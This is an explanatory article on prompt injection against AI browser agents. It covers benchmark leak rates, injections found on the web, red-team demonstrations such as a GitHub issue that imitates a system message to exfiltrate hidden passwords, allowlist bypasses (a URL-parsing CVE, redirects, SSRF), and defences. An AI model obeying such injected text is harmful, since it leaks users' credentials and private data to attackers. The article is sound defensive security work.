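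Comet and Atlas had only three runs per combination because someone had to operate them by hand. A result of 1 in 3 for banking and 3 in 3 for email could easily be chance, so these results can't reliably rank the categories. The totals are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs (66%), and Comet in 61% to 67%, depending on the model. Commercial browsers with safety training therefore leaked the data in most runs, at least under the conditions of this test.

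Leak rates depended heavily on the type of sink page. With GPT-5.4 and handwritten text, BrowserOS leaked in at most 42% of runs on the Reddit pages, whatever the source, but on Google Forms it leaked in every run for nine of the ten source categories. Comet leaked in 87 of 90 runs on the forms, and Atlas in 29 of 30. The attacker owns the form and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so the agent probably treats a request for personal details as part of the task.

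Improving the text with a model usually raised the rates. For airline data and Reddit, the rate for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 rose from 11% to 43%. But for VisualWebArena with o3, the improved text lowered them in most combinations. Newer models did not always leak less. In SeeAct, GPT-5.4 leaked in at least 71% of runs in every combination, while o3 leaked in as few as 42%.

The test favours the attacker in several ways. The hostile text is written to extract the exact information the user has just handled, whereas a real attacker would have to guess whether the last site was a bank or a pharmacy. The text also sits in the post or comment that the user has asked the agent to answer, and the agent always visits the two pages in succession in the same conversation. The strict counting rule has the opposite effect, because it excludes partial leaks, such as a card number with one digit missing.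 The rates are best read as the risk once an agent with fresh private data in its history has encountered text written to extract that data, rather than the risk per page visited.

Results were similar on saved copies of real pages, where BrowserOS leaked in 40–100% of runs. The synthetic pages therefore do not seem to explain the high rates.

A few months earlier, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini did not act on a simple instruction written by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who had not tried to make it sophisticated. Wang and colleagues designed their text to look natural on each site, and Comet followed it most of the time. Blocking a crude attack therefore appears to be weak evidence that a browser will block a careful one.

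#### Leaks without an attacker

SOPBench also includes a test with no hostile text. Wang and colleagues put a source page in a frame inside the sink page, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the sink page in every run, with all three models and in all nine combinations they tried.

How much the agent did wrong is debatable, because the frame was part of what the user had asked it to summarise. A person might have done the same, but would probably have noticed that the box belonged to a public discussion and the frame to their health insurer. The rules on frames and cookies would keep most such private pages from appearing inside another site, so the 100% figure applies to a fairly unusual layout.

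In a control test where the two pages were separate and contained no hostile text, Wang and colleagues saw no leaks. This means that the attacker's text caused the leaks in the main test, and that the agents were not leaking private data at random as they moved between sites.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

People are already putting such text on public websites. In April 2026, Google described a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Most of the first matches were false alarms from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google removed these with the help of its Gemini model and human reviewers. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks.

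The malicious prompt injections Google found were mostly crude. Some instructed an assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. According to the findings quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of the injected text came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking and had not copied the advanced methods in recent research. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are. Google left social media for a separate study, so the scan missed much of the text that strangers post on trusted sites, which is the kind of text Brave used against Comet.

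*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found confirmed injections on thousands of pages, across all three of its data sources. Most came from a fairly small set of templates that recurred with slight changes. This suggests that people are copying working examples, which would let someone with little skill carry out an attack. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). These findings cover text placed on web pages and don't show that any agent obeyed it.

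Researchers, meanwhile, kept breaking current products through the summer of 2026:

- In June, the security company LayerX persuaded AI browsers that they were playing a game with its own rules, and all six of the tools it tested leaked data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported it.
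- In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. Claude for Chrome was among the targets.
- In August, Zenity Labs presented a group of attacks called PleaseFix at the Black Hat security conference. The user asks the agent to sort the inbox, and one email leads it to read files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере*, adds shopping at the victim's expense to the list. The user never has to open the email.

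In these demonstrations, researchers played both attacker and victim. The results prove that the products were vulnerable when tested, but they don't show how often criminals exploit the weakness. The public record for 2026 seems to contain many hostile pages and many successful demonstrations, but no well-documented case in which text on a web page made a browser agent lose its user's money or data.

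This is only somewhat reassuring. Companies may consider a demonstration too incomplete to act on. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection, and the University of Washington says Perplexity declined it too. Victims may also not know what happened to them. If Ana's agent changed her email address last Tuesday, the shop's records would show a logged-in customer using the normal form with a valid cookie and a valid token. She would probably suspect a stolen password. The evidence that a review caused the change would be in the agent's history, if she had kept it.

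## Can passwords be kept from the model and from hostile pages?

While the agent's browser is logged in, a hostile review can lead the agent to misuse Ana's account without her password. Once her session expires, the agent needs the password to sign in again. If Ana writes it into the task, the agent program sends it to the model's provider at every step, because the task is part of each prompt. The password may then stay in the provider's logs and in saved conversations, and the model may repeat it in an answer.

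Secret placeholders, such as `SHOP_PASSWORD` in the earlier login example, prevent this kind of accident. They offer much less protection against a hostile page, which can trick the model into typing a password it has never seen.

### How a placeholder works

In the 0.x releases of browser-use, the developer gave the agent a list of names and values:

```python
agent = Agent(
    task='Log into shop.example with username x_user and password x_pass',
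    sensitive_data={'x_user': 'ana@example.com', 'x_pass': 'correct-lamp-47'},
)
```

Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* page for those releases explains the two halves of the method, replacing the name on the way to the page and hiding the value on the way back. In Ana's case it works like this:

1. The library puts the names `x_user` and `x_pass` into the prompt and keeps the values in the Python program.
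2. The model finds the password box and asks the library to type `<secret>x_pass</secret>` into it.
3. The library replaces this tag with `correct-lamp-47` and types that into the page.
4. Before it calls the model again, the library searches the new page's text for Ana's values and turns any match back into a tag.

The last step is needed because websites often display what people have typed, as in "Signed in as ana@example.com". The provider's logs therefore contain `x_pass` instead of the password, and the model cannot accidentally include the password in a summary.

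However, the model can't make choices that depend on a value it doesn't know. An older version of Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* page gives the example of an agent that has to pick a birth date, 1990-12-31, from a calendar. The agent can type the whole date but can't tell which month to click, so the developer has to write a separate function to pick the date.

In version 1.0, the model writes `type_secret('x_pass')` in its Python code. Code can transform a value before printing it, so the library now looks for several altered forms as well as the original. According to Browser Use's *Sensitive data* page for version 1.0, these include the value reversed, in capitals, and in common encodings such as base64. The library hides values of fewer than four characters only where they stand alone, so a card's three-digit security code could remain visible inside a longer number.

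Playwright MCP does much the same with a file of names and values that the developer supplies through the `--secrets` option. Playwright calls this feature "a convenience, not a security boundary".

### How a GitHub issue obtained a hidden password

In May 2025, Mudryi and colleagues at ARIMLABS showed how a web page could get a password that the model had never seen. They ran browser-use 0.1.44 with GPT-4o and gave the agent two made-up secrets, `x_username` and `x_password`. The task was to open a GitHub repository and read its issues, which didn't require a login.

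One issue contained text that imitated a system message. It told the model to forget its task, visit a website the researchers controlled, collect every secret tag in the prompt, join the tags with `&` and submit the result. The tags were easy to find because browser-use had listed them for the model. When the model typed them into the researchers' site, browser-use replaced each one with its real value, as it would have on any page.

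The placeholder kept the password out of both the prompt and the model's reply, as designed, but the library never checked which site would receive it.

Mudryi and colleagues rated the problem 8.8 out of 10 for severity. They didn't report how many times they tried the attack, so their result shows that the leak was possible but not how often it would have happened. They attributed it partly to the prompt, which had no warning about instructions in web pages and placed the page's text at the end, where text tends to have more influence on a model's output. A better prompt might have made the attack less likely to succeed, but the library would still have typed the password on the wrong site whenever the model's output included that action.

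### What browser-use has changed since

The library now lets developers bind a secret to a site:

| Version | Secret with no site named | Secret bound to a site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.44 (May 2025) | Typed on any page | Not available |
| Later 0.x releases | Typed on any page | Typed only if the page's address matches |
| 1.0.8 (November 2026) | Typed on any page | Typed only if the frame receiving the keystrokes matches |

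With a bound secret, the ARIMLABS instruction would no longer have worked as written. In Browser Use's tests for the later 0.x releases, the library left the tag unchanged unless the address matched, so the hostile site would have received the text `<secret>x_password</secret>`. These releases also checked that every site named for a secret was on the agent's list of allowed sites. (The same team had found a way around that list in 0.1.44, which the developers fixed in the next version.)

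Binding is still optional, and the unbound form is shorter to write. The 0.x documentation used the unbound form as its active example, with the bound form commented out below it. A developer who copies the unbound form into version 1.0.8 still relies on the model to ignore a hostile instruction, as in May 2025. Today's models may be better than GPT-4o at ignoring such instructions, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the demonstration on the new version.

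In version 1.0, an attacker can also bypass `type_secret`, because the passwords are in the same process that runs the model's Python. A misled model could write code that reads a password and sends it to the attacker over the network. Binding wouldn't stop this, because it applies only to typing. Redaction wouldn't either, because the code can send the password without showing it to the model.

Browser Use says the feature "is not a sandbox" and recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted tasks. The library withholds environment variables with names such as `API_KEY` from the process that runs the model's code. But on an ordinary computer, that code can still read the user's files and the environment of the program that started the agent, where developers often keep passwords. A container limits what else the code can find, but the passwords the developer gave the agent are still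 inside it.

The hosted version of Browser Use keeps secrets such as passwords on the company's server until the agent requests them by alias. This removes the easiest way for the agent to read a password, but the agent can still read it from the page after the server types it in. Browser Use therefore warns that aliases "do not guarantee that the agent cannot see the value".

### Binding a secret to the right frame

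The same binding can cover different sites in different products. In the 0.x library, `example.com` matched only that exact host over HTTPS, and developers had to write `*.example.com` to include subdomains. In the hosted service, `example.com` always includes its subdomains, so a binding copied from the library may cover more sites than the developer intended. The library rejected patterns such as `google.*` because anyone could register a matching name under another ending, such as `google.pizza`.

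Checking the page's address isn't enough if the page contains frames from other companies. Browser Use's documentation for the hosted service gives the example of a shop that embeds its card fields from `payments.bigcommerce.com`. Suppose that Ana's shop does the same, and that she has stored her card number under the alias `card_number`, bound to `shop.example`. The purchase then goes like this:

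1. The agent clicks on the card box and asks the server to type `card_number`.
2. The server checks which frame contains the selected box. The browser's address bar shows `shop.example`, but the frame comes from `payments.bigcommerce.com`.
3. That host isn't on the list for `card_number`, so the server refuses with the error `domain_not_allowed` and reports the frame's origin.
4. Ana confirms that this is the shop's real payment provider, adds it to the list and sends the new list with a follow-up run.

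The binding now reads:

```json
{ "allowedDomains": ["shop.example", "payments.bigcommerce.com"] }
```

If the shop never asks for card numbers on its own pages, Ana could remove `shop.example` from this list. She should not shorten the second entry to `bigcommerce.com`, because that would cover all the payment company's other subdomains.

The extra step is a nuisance in an honest shop, but it protects Ana from an advertiser whose frame contains a box labelled "Confirm your password". If the agent checked only the page's address, it could fill in that box, because the page belongs to the shop. Checking the frame's address would prevent this. browser-use 1.0 makes this check and gets the frame's address from the browser, since a script on the page could falsify it. If the library can't determine which frame will receive the keystrokes, it doesn't type a bound secret.

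The protection depends on how people respond to the error message. A developer in a hurry might allow whatever origin it names, or write a program that does so automatically, and the advertiser's frame would get the password on the second attempt.

Frame binding also can't protect a password from other users of the right site, because it checks which host a box belongs to but not what the box is for. An attacker could post a review on the lamp's page that tells the agent to type `x_pass` into the shop's own review form and publish it. The host would match, and the attacker could then read Ana's password in the published review. This is the ARIMLABS attack carried out within a single site. It would also work with a GitHub password in the comment box under the issue.

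### Screenshots

Redaction searches only text, so it can't remove a password from a screenshot. Most password boxes show only dots, but many login forms have a button that reveals the password, and usernames, card numbers and one-time codes usually appear in full. If the agent takes a screenshot while any of these are visible, the model provider receives them.

The browser-use documentation recommended `use_vision=False` for agents with secrets. Browser Use says that in version 1.0 this setting also removes the screenshots from the automatic check at the end of a run. Playwright MCP has a similar option, `--image-responses omit`. Claude in Chrome relies more heavily on images. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, it takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, so users may want to close any page with private details first.

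Without screenshots, an agent can't use canvas drawings or recognise unlabelled icons. A developer could limit this problem by having the agent sign in during a short run with screenshots off, then starting the real task in the same browser with screenshots on.

Even with the model's screenshots turned off, people watching a cloud browser's live view can see what the agent types, and a session recording may capture it on video.

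### Password managers

A password manager such as 1Password already stores a website with each login, so it can supply the binding as well as the password. Browser Use offers three main ways to connect it to the hosted agent:

| Connection | Who approves each login | Where the password may go | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole vault | Nobody | The websites saved with each login, and their subdomains | Yes, once it is on the page |
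| A single field from one login | Nobody | The hosts that the developer lists | Yes, once it is on the page |
| The user's personal 1Password | The user, in the 1Password app | The login form, which 1Password fills in itself | The password is never passed to the agent |

The whole-vault option makes every supported login in the vault available to the run, including those the task doesn't need, so the company recommends a separate vault for the agent. The option skips logins with no saved website. A developer can override the saved websites with one list for the entire vault, but then the agent could type a bank password on a shop's site.

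Browserless, another company that rents out browsers, has a less careful default. Its 1Password connection also accepts a list of permitted origins, but if the developer leaves the list out, the service can fill the secret into any public HTTPS site. This is the same gap as in browser-use 0.1.44.

The third option is safer because the agent takes no part in filling in the form. 1Password describes a similar arrangement for Claude in some detail:

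1. Claude asks for a login and may give a reason. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins and does not assume that it is true.
2. The 1Password app shows the user the request. The user can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
3. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the form, but only if the page matches a website saved with the login, and then submits it.
4. If the form goes through, the password has left the page before Claude looks again. If it doesn't, 1Password clears the boxes first.

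If the software works as described, this prevents both the ARIMLABS attack and the one through the shop's review form, because the agent has no placeholder to type and never sees a page with the password still in a box. The login page's own scripts can still read the password, as they can when a person signs in.

The user has to be available to approve the login, so this doesn't work for tasks that run while the user is away. The Claude version asks again in every new session and discards approved logins after nine hours at most. In a version for developers who run their own agents on Browser Use's browsers, an approval lasts 30 days, so the agent can sign in repeatedly without asking. Those developers must pause the agent themselves each time a password is filled in, or the model can read the password while it is on the page.

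1Password says the Claude version doesn't support passkeys, which replace a password with a key stored on a device. It also may not work with buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

### Signing in beforehand

The surest way to keep a password from an agent is for Ana to sign in herself and let the agent use a saved profile or a storage-state file. The older Browser Use page, though it was about placeholders, recommended this approach instead for login credentials.

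A hijacked agent without the password can still misuse the open session, and its code may be able to copy the session cookie. But a cookie works for only one site, while people often use the same password on several. The agent would also have to stop wherever a site asks for the password again before an important change.

Signing in beforehand doesn't protect passwords stored inside the account. In the LayerX test, the six AI browsers handed over credentials from an account the user was already signed in to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, none of the six recognised this as a violation of its rules. A developer's private code repository may contain dozens of such credentials, which the agent can obtain just by reading them.

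### One-time codes

Many sites ask for a six-digit code after the password, so that a thief who has only the password can't get in. If the code comes from an authenticator app, the site and the app share a secret called a seed, which the site usually presents as a QR code during setup. Both calculate the same code from the seed and the current time, and the code typically changes every 30 seconds. Anyone who has the seed can calculate every future code until the user resets the seed.

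browser-use can do this calculation for the agent. The developer stores the seed as a secret with a name ending in `bu_2fa_code`, and the library types the current code, never the seed itself. If a hostile page tricks the agent into typing an unbound code, the attacker gets one code and has to use it within seconds. But in version 1.0 the seed is in the same process as the password, and the model's Python can read both. An attacker who gets that code to run would have everything needed to sign in as Ana next month.

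A password vault can have the same weakness. Browser Use's whole-vault connection supplies passwords, one-time codes and the answers to security questions together. To supply the answers, it passes on every custom text field the user has filled in on a login, so the agent would also receive a PIN that Ana had noted there.

Browser Use's 0.x guide describes a Gmail connection that lets the agent read emailed codes from the inbox. It can also read the password-reset links that most sites send there. An agent that can read Ana's main mailbox could therefore get into accounts whose passwords she never gave it. The attack on Perplexity Comet relied on this kind of access.

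The guide also suggests AgentMail, which provides disposable inboxes. If Ana opens a separate shop account for the agent with an AgentMail address, the agent can receive the account's codes without seeing the rest of her mail. With her existing account, she can enter the code herself and then let the agent continue, which keeps the second factor on her phone.

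## Does a list of allowed sites confine the agent?

Binding a password to the shop's website limits where the agent can type it, but the agent can still open other sites and give them Ana's name, address or orders. An allowlist, a list of the only sites or origins the agent may visit, is meant to prevent this. If Ana's agent may open only `shop.example`, an injected instruction to visit the attacker's site should fail even when the model follows it, so the defence doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

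How much the list stops depends on where software checks it:

| Where | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program | `allowed_domains` in browser-use 0.x | Addresses the agent asks to open, and pages after they load |
| The browser | `--allowed-domains` in agent-browser, a command-line tool for agents | Each request the browser makes, with some gaps |
| The network | A firewall around the browser's machine | Each connection, including those made by other programs |

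Company administrators can also restrict Chrome with settings called enterprise policies. Amazon's hosted browsers now support these policies, according to AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026).

### CVE-2025-47241: how a colon defeated the list

Before version 0.1.45, browser-use had a mistake in the code that compared an address with the list. A web address can include a username and password in front of the host, separated from it by an `@`:

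```
https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080
        username    password  host  port
```

Suppose the list contains only `example.com`. Slightly simplified from the code in OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), the check handled this address as follows:

```python
domain = urlparse(url).netloc.lower()  # example.com:pass@localhost:8080
if ':' in domain:
    domain = domain.split(':')[0]      # example.com
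return domain in allowed_domains       # True
```

1. The first line takes everything between `https://` and the next slash. This part of an address is called the authority.
2. The next two lines are meant to remove a port number, as in `example.com:443`. They cut the text at the first colon and keep the left side. Here the first colon comes after the username, so what remains is `example.com`.
3. The last line finds `example.com` on the list and approves the address.
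4. The browser then reads the same address correctly. It connects to port 8080 on `localhost`, the agent's own machine, and treats `example.com` and `pass` as login details.

A hostile page could therefore send a misled agent to a private service on that machine. It could also send the agent to the attacker's own site with the URL `https://example.com:pass@evil.example`.

The fix compares only the actual hostname with the list (pirate, 2025, *fix security issue with url parsing*). Its tests cover four deceptive addresses. Only the one with a plain colon before the `@` would have passed the old check, but the others, such as `https://example.com@malicious.com`, guard against similar mistakes. The old code also wrongly refused `https://user:password@example.com` when `example.com` was permitted, because it extracted `user` as the hostname.

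OSV's entry, which GitHub reviewed, scores the flaw 9.3 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) has a score of 4.0 from MITRE, the organisation that assigned the CVE number. Both assume that the attacker works over the network and needs no account, but they differ on four points:

| | 9.3 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Loss of confidential data | High | None |
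| Unauthorised changes | None | Low |
| Disruption of service | Low | None |

Neither entry explains its values. The higher score seems to include what an attacker could read after getting past the list, while the lower one seems to cover only the broken rule. The damage estimate affects the score more than the difficulty estimate does. Changing only MITRE's difficulty value to "Low" would have raised its score to 5.8, while adopting the other entry's three damage values instead would have raised it to 7.5.

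MITRE rated the flaw's impact on confidential data as "None", which looks too low, since the agent could have carried Ana's data to a forbidden site. But it also rated the difficulty of an attack as "Low" without accounting for the attacker's need to mislead the model first. Mudryi and colleagues, who found the flaw, called it critical because the list was the only security mechanism in the library.

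### Redirects, clicks and new tabs

Even if the software reads every address correctly, the browser may end up somewhere else. Many websites have a page that forwards visitors to another address. If Ana's shop has one that accepts any destination, an injected review could tell the agent to open this:

```
https://shop.example/out?to=https://evil.example/?name=Ana
```

The address passes the check because its host is `shop.example`. The shop's server replies with a redirect, and the browser requests the attacker's page with Ana's name in the address. Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation* calls this a server redirect. In a client redirect, the first page loads and its HTML or a script then sends the browser elsewhere.

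Playwright warns that the origin lists in Playwright MCP do not affect redirects and are "not a security boundary". A developer who sets `--allowed-origins` to the shop can't rely on it to stop this attack. In 2025, Playwright presented the lists as a way to ensure that an agent accessed only trusted content. In March 2026, *Blocked website bypasses restriction by redirecting to a different domain* (jlee53, 2026) reported a similar mistake, since fixed, in WebKit's content restrictions.

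The 0.x releases of browser-use did more checking. A copy of the code shows checks before the agent opened an address, after a page had loaded, and when a new tab appeared. The check after loading also covered links, which matters because a click doesn't give the library the destination in advance. If the new page wasn't on the list, the library tried to close the tab.

That should normally have kept the attacker's page away from the model, but the attacker's server had already received the request, including Ana's name. A check that runs after a page loads can't stop the browser from sending data in the request for that page.

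OpenClaw tries to act earlier. Its rules block private network addresses by default, along with any hosts the developer names. While the agent clicks or types, and for a short time afterwards, OpenClaw intercepts attempts to load a forbidden page, including inside a frame, before the browser sends the request. It then checks the final address as well. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* lists what can still get through:

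- the intermediate steps of a redirect
- the first request from a pop-up window
- traffic from service workers, which are scripts a website can run in the background
- page scripts that wait until the short interception period has ended
- some of the files a page loads, such as images

For complete prevention, OpenClaw recommends controls outside the browser.

The same applies to browser-use 1.0, because even a perfect check inside the browser would miss requests that the model's Python sends directly.

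### Frames, images and scripts

Opening one Wikipedia page took 29 requests in a test by aq17 (2026), in *Add domain-firewall skill*. One fetched the page itself and 28 fetched other resources. Some allowlists check only the first kind. Browserbase's *Allowed Domains* describes an experimental setting that covers the page in the main window but not its frames, images, scripts or background requests. (Browserbase rents out browsers for agents.)

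An attacker can use both omissions. An advertiser's frame can place instructions in the agent's outline of the page even if the advertiser isn't on the list. If the agent can run JavaScript, an injected instruction could make it load an image from `https://evil.example/?name=Ana`. The attacker would then receive the name while the address bar still showed the shop's address.

agent-browser checks these requests too. Its list covers images, scripts and background requests as well as pages, and it turns off WebRTC, a system for direct connections between browsers, because that traffic would bypass the check. Some other long-lived connections are harder to control. For WebSockets, the tool replaces the function that opens a connection, and a script might be able to restore the original. agent-browser's *Security* therefore recommends forbidding the agent from running its own JavaScript when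 the list is in use.

Such a strict list takes more work to maintain. Most websites load fonts, scripts or images from content delivery networks (CDNs), companies that store copies of files on servers around the world. Pages break if the developer leaves these networks off the list. agent-browser also does not let developers combine its allowlist with an existing Chrome profile or a saved login, because pages from that earlier state could run before the controls are ready. Ana's agent would therefore have to sign in to the shop each time.

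### Names that cover more than they seem to

Developers can also write a broader list than they intended, because tools interpret the same pattern differently, as they do for secret bindings. At Browserbase, `example.com` covers every subdomain. The pattern `.example.com`, with a dot in front, has three meanings in AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), AWS's *Using browser proxies* and Chromium's *URL Blocklist filter format*:

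| Where the developer writes `.example.com` | Matches `example.com`? | Matches `www.example.com`? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's network firewall | Yes | Yes |
| AWS's browser proxy settings | No | Yes |
| Chromium's URL filters | Yes | No |

For speed, browser-use 0.x stopped matching patterns once a list had 100 or more entries, according to Browser Use. On an allowlist, this would block some permitted subdomains, which a developer would soon notice. The same rule applied to `prohibited_domains`, the list of forbidden sites, so adding the hundredth entry would stop `*.gambling-site.net` from blocking subdomains, probably without anyone noticing.

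A wildcard is most dangerous when strangers can get their own subdomains or pages under the domain it covers. AWS's example firewall list includes `.amazonaws.com`, which the browser may need to reach Amazon's services. AWS warns that this entry also permits public storage and web endpoints on its cloud. Any AWS customer can create such an endpoint, so an attacker could set one up to receive Ana's data.

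Logins make the list longer. If Ana signs in to the shop with Google, the browser has to visit Google and return, so Browser Use tells customers of its older hosted service to include every domain in the login process. For Google, `accounts.google.com` is a safer entry than `*.google.com`, which also covers Google Forms, where an attacker can publish a form and read the answers.

The `allowedDomains` setting for secrets in the current version of that service doesn't limit which sites the agent can visit, so it can't replace such a list.

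### Internal addresses

An agent on a company's machine may be able to open pages that outsiders can't reach, such as an administration panel on `localhost` or a printer on the office network. Cloud machines often have a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where programs can get information about the machine and sometimes temporary keys to the company's cloud account. An attack that gets a program to make such requests is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

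A strict allowlist should block internal addresses because they aren't on it, but a blocklist will miss any that nobody has added. *fix(security): add SSRF protection to browser_navigate* describes an agent whose browser tool checked only a blocklist, so it could open `localhost`, private networks and the metadata service. The agent's tools for reading web pages and images already rejected such addresses.

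Developers disagree about whether a browser on a personal computer should block private addresses. Nous Research's Hermes Agent lets a local browser open them when the agent also has a local terminal, because the terminal can reach them anyway. This is reasonable, but a developer who wants to keep the agent away from private addresses has to restrict both the browser and the terminal.

The owner of a listed site can also get around a name check by pointing the site's name at 127.0.0.1, as in the DNS rebinding attack on Playwright MCP, because the name still matches the list. To catch this, software has to check the IP address that the name resolves to.

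### What a firewall or proxy adds

A firewall outside the browser can check connections that the browser's own controls miss. In AWS's design, the browser runs on a private network with no direct route to the internet, and all its traffic passes through a firewall. The browser's first message in an encrypted connection normally includes the server's name, unencrypted, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). The firewall drops the connection if that name isn't on the list of allowed sites.

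The redirect to `evil.example` would therefore fail, and so would a request for an image from a forbidden site or a request to one from a Python script on the same network. The attacker might learn that someone tried to connect, but would not receive the page address containing Ana's name. The firewall also logs the attempt, which may alert the developer to an injection. If the agent program runs behind the same firewall, the list must also include the model's provider.

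Because the rest of the traffic is encrypted, the firewall can't see which page the agent opens or what it sends. A request to read the lamp's reviews and one to publish Ana's address in a review both go to `shop.example`.

Code written by a misled model could also give a false server name, connecting to the attacker's IP address while giving the shop's name in the first message. The code could also look up `ana-smith.evil.example` in DNS, which would send her name to the attacker's DNS server without connecting to a website. AWS recommends adding a DNS firewall, which can block such lookups.

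To see more detail, the firewall has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* needs this to filter by URL path, for example to allow `/orders` and block `/account`. With decrypted traffic, AWS's firewall can also search requests for patterns such as card numbers. But the browser has to trust the firewall's certificate, and the firewall can read Ana's password and session cookie, so the firewall itself needs strong protection.

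A filtering proxy, which makes web requests on the browser's behalf, can apply a similar list, but configuring the browser to use one isn't enough. AWS says its browser proxy setting does not guarantee that all traffic will pass through the proxy. Playwright MCP also has a proxy option, but code that runs in the server process can bypass it. The surrounding container or network should block every connection that doesn't go through the proxy.

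### Which attacks are left

An allowlist works best for a narrow, repeated task. In aq17's demonstration, a page with a hidden instruction led an unprotected agent to send a session token to an attacker's address. When each page request was first checked against an allowlist, the browser blocked the visit and the attacker received nothing. This was one test by the tool's own developer, but the result is expected when the data has to go to an unlisted site.

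The attacks from earlier parts of Ana's story and the published demonstrations fare quite differently:

| Attack | Effect of a well-enforced allowlist |
|---|---|
| A GitHub issue sends hidden passwords to another website | Stopped if that website isn't listed |
| A fake warranty form asks for Ana's card details | Stopped if the form's site isn't listed |
| An advertiser's frame gives the agent instructions | Stopped if the list also covers frames |
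| A Reddit comment leads the agent to a login code in Gmail | Stopped if Gmail isn't listed |
| A review makes the agent change Ana's email address | Not stopped |
| A review makes the agent publish Ana's home address at the shop | Not stopped |

The last two happen entirely within a site that Ana's task requires. AWS's *Nova Act SDK security* recommends domain restrictions to developers who use Amazon's browser agent, but also warns that posts and comments on trusted websites can contain injected commands.

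For open-ended research, the developer often can't write the list in advance. In Chrome with Gemini, Google's software chooses the relevant origins for each task and sorts them into two lists. The agent may only read origins on the first list, but may also click and type on those on the second. If Ana only wants a summary of the lamp's reviews, the shop can be on the first list, and a hostile review can't make the agent fill in her account settings. Checking her delivery date requires clicks, so the shop has to be on the second list, where a hostile review can again lead the agent to fill in those settings.

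## Which defences stop injected instructions, and at what cost?

An allowlist can't stop the review that makes Ana's agent change her email address, because the agent needs to use the shop's site for its task. AI companies mainly respond by making their models less likely to obey such text. Their methods are already in use and stop nearly all attacks in the companies' own tests. Researchers have also built systems that restrict what an agent can do even when its model obeys. Some of these systems offer a guarantee, but the most complete one needs websites to label their pages.

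### Training, warnings and classifiers

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning. Claude practises tasks, and a scoring system rewards it for refusing malicious instructions, even ones that sound official or urgent. Another method, instruction-hierarchy training, teaches a model to prioritise its user's instructions over text that its tools return.

A developer can also add a warning about injections to the system prompt, which costs almost nothing. BrowserOS does this, but with GPT-5.4-mini it still leaked private data in more than 80% of runs in 21 of SOPBench's 50 site combinations. SeeAct, an older agent, did so in 32 with the same model. Wang and colleagues think such warnings may explain part of the difference, though the two programs differ in many other ways.

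Claude in Chrome uses two classifiers, which are separate models that look for attacks. One checks incoming content, and the other checks each action before it runs. When either flags a risk, the software blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval.

Classifiers can miss attacks or raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on pages from SOPBench with hostile text and on the same number of clean pages from real websites. The ranges cover five kinds of site, with 100 hostile and 100 clean pages for each:

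| Detector | Hostile pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

WebSentinel missed almost no attacks, but it would wrongly flag between one and nine of every 20 clean pages. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed about half of the attacks. The hostile pages were mostly synthetic and the clean ones real, so the two sets of pages aren't perfectly matched. The comparison also doesn't cover the classifiers inside Claude in Chrome.

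### What the published success rates mean

Anthropic has published several injection rates for browser use. An early test of its Chrome extension gave an adaptive attacker, which kept trying and combining known techniques, 100 attempts in each test environment. A later test covered the extension with Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the most striking figure for Claude Opus 5, along with results from a more general test by the security company Gray Swan.

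| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser extension, adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% against the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser extension with its safeguards, combined known techniques, number of attempts not stated | Under 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

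These tests differ too much to show a single trend, but they suggest that browser agents have become much harder to attack. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), however, the model has become more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. If Ana copied a seller's message into her task, for example, she might bypass some of the model's protection against instructions in web pages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November. Comparable figures for browsers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity are hard to find.

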